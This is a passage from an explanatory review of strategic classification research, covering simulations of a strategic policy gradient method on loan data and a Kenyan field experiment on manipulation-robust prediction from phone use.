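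| Method | Value in best round | Value in last round | Agents who changed u | Average change in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rule | 2.92 | 2.92 | 37.5% | 0.74 |
| Plain policy gradient | 2.96 | 2.89 | 30.8% | 0.59 |
| End-to-end | 2.76 | 2.76 | 24.3% | 0.48 |
| Strategic policy gradient | 5.26 | 5.23 | 74.4% | 1.87 |

The end-to-end version did worst because its response model learned almost nothing. Its estimated response term was close to zero, and the policy hardly changed after the warm-up.

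The large gain comes from getting agents to move to a higher level of u than they would under the cutoff rule. For example, treating an agent whose fixed features contribute −1 is worth −6, −3.5, −1, 1.5 or 4 at levels 0 to 4 of u. The cutoff rule treats this agent at levels 3 and 4, so if they start at level 1 they move to 3 and stop, and treating them is worth 1.5. A policy that treats them only at level 4 gets them to move to that level, at a cost to them of 0.3, and treating them is then worth 4.

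The same reasoning gives the best possible policy. People lose 0.4 by moving up four levels, which is less than the value of guaranteed treatment, so the deployer can treat people only at level 4, and only if their treatment effect there is positive. If the weights on the fixed features are of typical size, this policy is worth about 5.3. The strategic policy gradient therefore came close to the maximum, using a policy network with no prior information about where the best policy was.

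But a deployer could have guessed this rule without a response model, since it requires only an estimate of the treatment effect. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the method with this rule. They varied the cost per level, but the same rule is still best at 0.05 and 0.15, and the method's value barely changed (5.22 and 5.25). All ten seeds share one set of weights, so the small spread between runs doesn't show how the method would do on a different population.

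### Noisy agents, another classifier and coarser levels

Chen and colleagues then changed how agents respond. In one variant, agents misjudge their approval chances by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which equals the cost of moving one level. In the second, agents choose a level at random, with probability proportional to exp(5 × (approval chance − cost)). An agent at level 0 who is certain of approval at level 4 and certain of refusal elsewhere then reports level 4 about 90% of the time. If every level has the same approval chance, the agent still leaves level 0 more than half the time, even though moving doesn't improve its chance of approval.

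The method again did much better than the cutoff rule, the only competitor in these two tests. The result is useful because the response model had the same form in every case, whereas a method that assumes a utility function would have needed a different one. These variants also make people's responses smoother, which suits a gradient method.

A Gaussian process classifier performed almost the same as the neural network in the main test, and both learned quickly. This brings the experiments a little closer to the assumptions of the convergence theorem.

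The last variation gave agents more levels than the deployer recorded. With 15 true levels and 10 recorded ones, the value was almost as high as in the main test. With 50 true levels, it fell by about 0.5, or a tenth. Recording only two to five levels reduced the value more, and the loss depended mainly on how many levels the deployer recorded, not how many the agents had. After the warm-up, the policy converged in about 30 rounds.

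### Simulated responses on real loan records

The loan test uses 307,508 real loan records with 55 usable fixed features. Chen and colleagues fitted two random forests to predict which borrowers would repay. The weaker forest's prediction, cut into ten levels, serves as the credit score that applicants can raise. The true repayment probability is a weighted average of the stronger forest's prediction (40%) and the reported score (60%). The applicants' scores, responses and repayments are therefore synthetic, and only their features are real.

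A default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, so a loan is profitable only if the repayment probability exceeds 80%. Lending to everyone loses 30,570 per application. Raising an applicant's score by one level adds 0.06 to the repayment probability, which is worth 30% of the loan amount to the bank, so the bank gains a lot by getting applicants to raise their scores.

The policy network has 25,741 parameters, and the warm-up takes 100 of the 300 rounds. Chen and colleagues left out the end-to-end version because it scales badly. Policy values in the table are in units of 100,000.

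| Cost per level | Cutoff rule | Plain gradient, best round | Plain gradient, last round | Strategic gradient, best round | Strategic gradient, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.35 | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| 0.15 | 1.74 | 2.50 | 2.28 | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| 0.20 | 1.71 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 3.13 | 3.08 |

The last round is the fairer comparison, because picking the best round takes hindsight. In the last round, the strategic gradient earned 49% more than the plain gradient at the lowest cost and 36% more at the highest.

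The plain gradient also did better than the cutoff rule, although the cutoff rule uses the true treatment effects. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that the cutoff rule may not be performatively stable in complex settings, can't be right, because treating everyone with a positive effect is the best policy on any fixed set of reports. More likely, the plain gradient hadn't yet reached the cutoff rule. A half-trained network gives higher approval chances at higher scores, which rewards applicants for going beyond the first profitable level. The plain gradient's value also fell between its best round and its last, as expected if it was slowly approaching the cutoff.

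When each level costs 0.1 to climb, an applicant can climb all nine for 0.9, so the best policy is again to approve people only at the top. The method found this policy, and every applicant who could be induced to move went to the highest score. A cost of 0.2 is a harder test because applicants who start five or more levels below the top gain nothing by going there, so the bank has to know how far each applicant can be induced to move. The method still did best, but its value oscillated more from round to round, and its standard error across seeds rose from nearly zero to about 0.1. Applicants moved almost the same average distance under the two gradient methods (1.26 levels against 1.25), so the extra earnings must come from which applicants moved and which ones the bank approved.

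Chen and colleagues report that the method falls back to the plain gradient at a cost of 0.3. They attribute the difficulty at high costs to the number of applicants who don't move, which blurs the estimated slope. This looks like a weakness of the method, since further gains still seem to have been possible. The applicants who moved at the lowest cost climbed about 2.5 levels on average. At a cost of 0.3 per level, climbing two levels would cost 0.6 and three would cost 0.9, so many of them would still do it for a certain approval. But the warm-up policies probably offered too little for each extra level to make anyone move, and a classifier trained on the resulting data would learn to predict that applicants stay where they are.

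### What the simulations leave out

No real person responded to a policy in any of these tests. In the main tests, every agent has the same cost and maximises the same simple formula. Lv and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, as evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from the rational behaviour such formulas assume. The simulations also leave out faked features, limits on how many people the deployer can approve, and delays before a loan's outcome is known.

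Chen and colleagues also left out black-box methods, which is reasonable with thousands of parameters. They left out methods that assume a utility function for the agents too, and this matters more. The simulated agents follow a formula with one unknown, the cost per level, and a deployer who assumed the right formula could estimate that cost from a few rounds. Such a method might have matched the learned classifier with a much shorter warm-up, and might have kept working at a cost of 0.3. A fair comparison would test both methods on agents whose behaviour fits neither model, but nobody has run one.

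### A field experiment in Kenya

The best evidence from real people comes from a method that does assume a utility. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, run in 2019 and January 2020. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and the later versions refine the analysis without adding new data.

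The setting imitates *digital credit*, small loans that lenders grant by phone after scoring how applicants use their phones. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app recorded people's phone use and paid them according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. People could change how they used their phones, but this didn't change their income, so all responses were gaming.

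The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour is to change. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others, the app offered a random participant a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers were negative, so people lost money for each call or text. Comparing the weeks showed how far each payment shifts each behaviour.

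Their model assumes that a person's cost of changing their behaviour rises with the square of the change, so the change equals the payment per action divided by a cost parameter. The table converts some of the estimates into the weekly change that one cent per action would produce in a typical person.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost parameter | Extra actions per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
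| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The responses were roughly proportional to the payments, as the model assumes, though people reacted less to negative payments. People also varied in their ability to change their behaviour, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

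The researchers then built two linear rules for each trait, with at most three behaviours in each. The standard rule is a LASSO regression, which picks the behaviours that best predict the trait when nobody is trying to influence the prediction. The *strategy-robust* rule minimises the prediction error after people have shifted their behaviour by the amounts the model predicts. Here are the two rules for income, in cents:

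| Behaviour | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule puts almost three quarters less weight on the number of texts sent, because people can so easily change how many they send. It keeps some weight on texts because they still carry some information about income. Excluding the behaviours that are easiest to change, as many companies do, would lose that information.

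### What happened when people knew the rule

In the final weeks, participants received messages offering them, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if the app judged them to have a high income. The app randomly chose which rule to use and whether to keep it secret or show the formula and a calculator for trying out different amounts of phone use. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid a person and what it should have paid given their actual trait. The table pools all the traits.

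| Situation | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason to respond | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When people knew the rule, the robust version had 11% lower error than the standard one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). Compared with using the standard rule without disclosing it, disclosing it raised the error by 23%, while switching to the robust version and disclosing that raised the error by only 9.3%.

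The bottom row shows that the model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the standard rule's. It was better at ranking rules than at predicting their exact errors. In an online appendix dated August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

When the rule was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. If a bank keeps its rule secret and applicants can't work it out, they may not respond in the way it has modelled. However, participants had only a week to learn the rule, while a lender's customers have much longer.

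The 11% result is hard to generalise. According to the appendix, the researchers favoured traits for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that these traits may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the robust rule's error was 5% lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.60, which is within the margin of error of both disclosed income rules ($3.68 and $3.48).

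The researchers also made mistakes in estimating the rules they deployed, and corrected these mistakes afterwards. Under the final model, the typical deployed rule still achieved an estimated 90% of the possible improvement. The main result also held when participants whom the app had previously paid for the same behaviours were left out, with errors of 4.68 and 4.11 under disclosure.

### What the Kenyan results imply for a learned response model

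Differences in how much people respond mattered most. If everyone shifted a behaviour by the same amount, a linear rule could subtract the shift through its constant term and lose no accuracy. Prediction suffers because some people shift much more than others, for reasons the deployer can't see. When Björkegren and colleagues removed this unexplained variation from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responds. Chen and colleagues' main simulations give every agent the same cost, so they omit the kind of variation that hurt prediction in Kenya. A classifier can represent such variation because it predicts probabilities, but no test measures how well.

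The random payments also vary people's incentives independently of who they are, which the warm-up of the strategic policy gradient does not do. A deployer could use such records either to train a classifier or to estimate costs. This requires a long measurement phase, however. In Kenya, recruiting participants and measuring costs took 19 weeks, and the researchers still had to ignore most effects of one behaviour on another because they couldn't measure them precisely.

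Asking people is a cheaper way to learn about the costs of changing behaviour than running an experiment. The researchers had 171 people, mostly online workers and a few experts, guess how Kenyans would change their phone use for a given payment. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). But in simulations based on the measured costs, a disclosed income rule built from the guesses had an error of 3.64, compared with 3.88 for the standard rule and 3.59 for the rule built from the experiment. The guesses made no difference for a test of intelligence.
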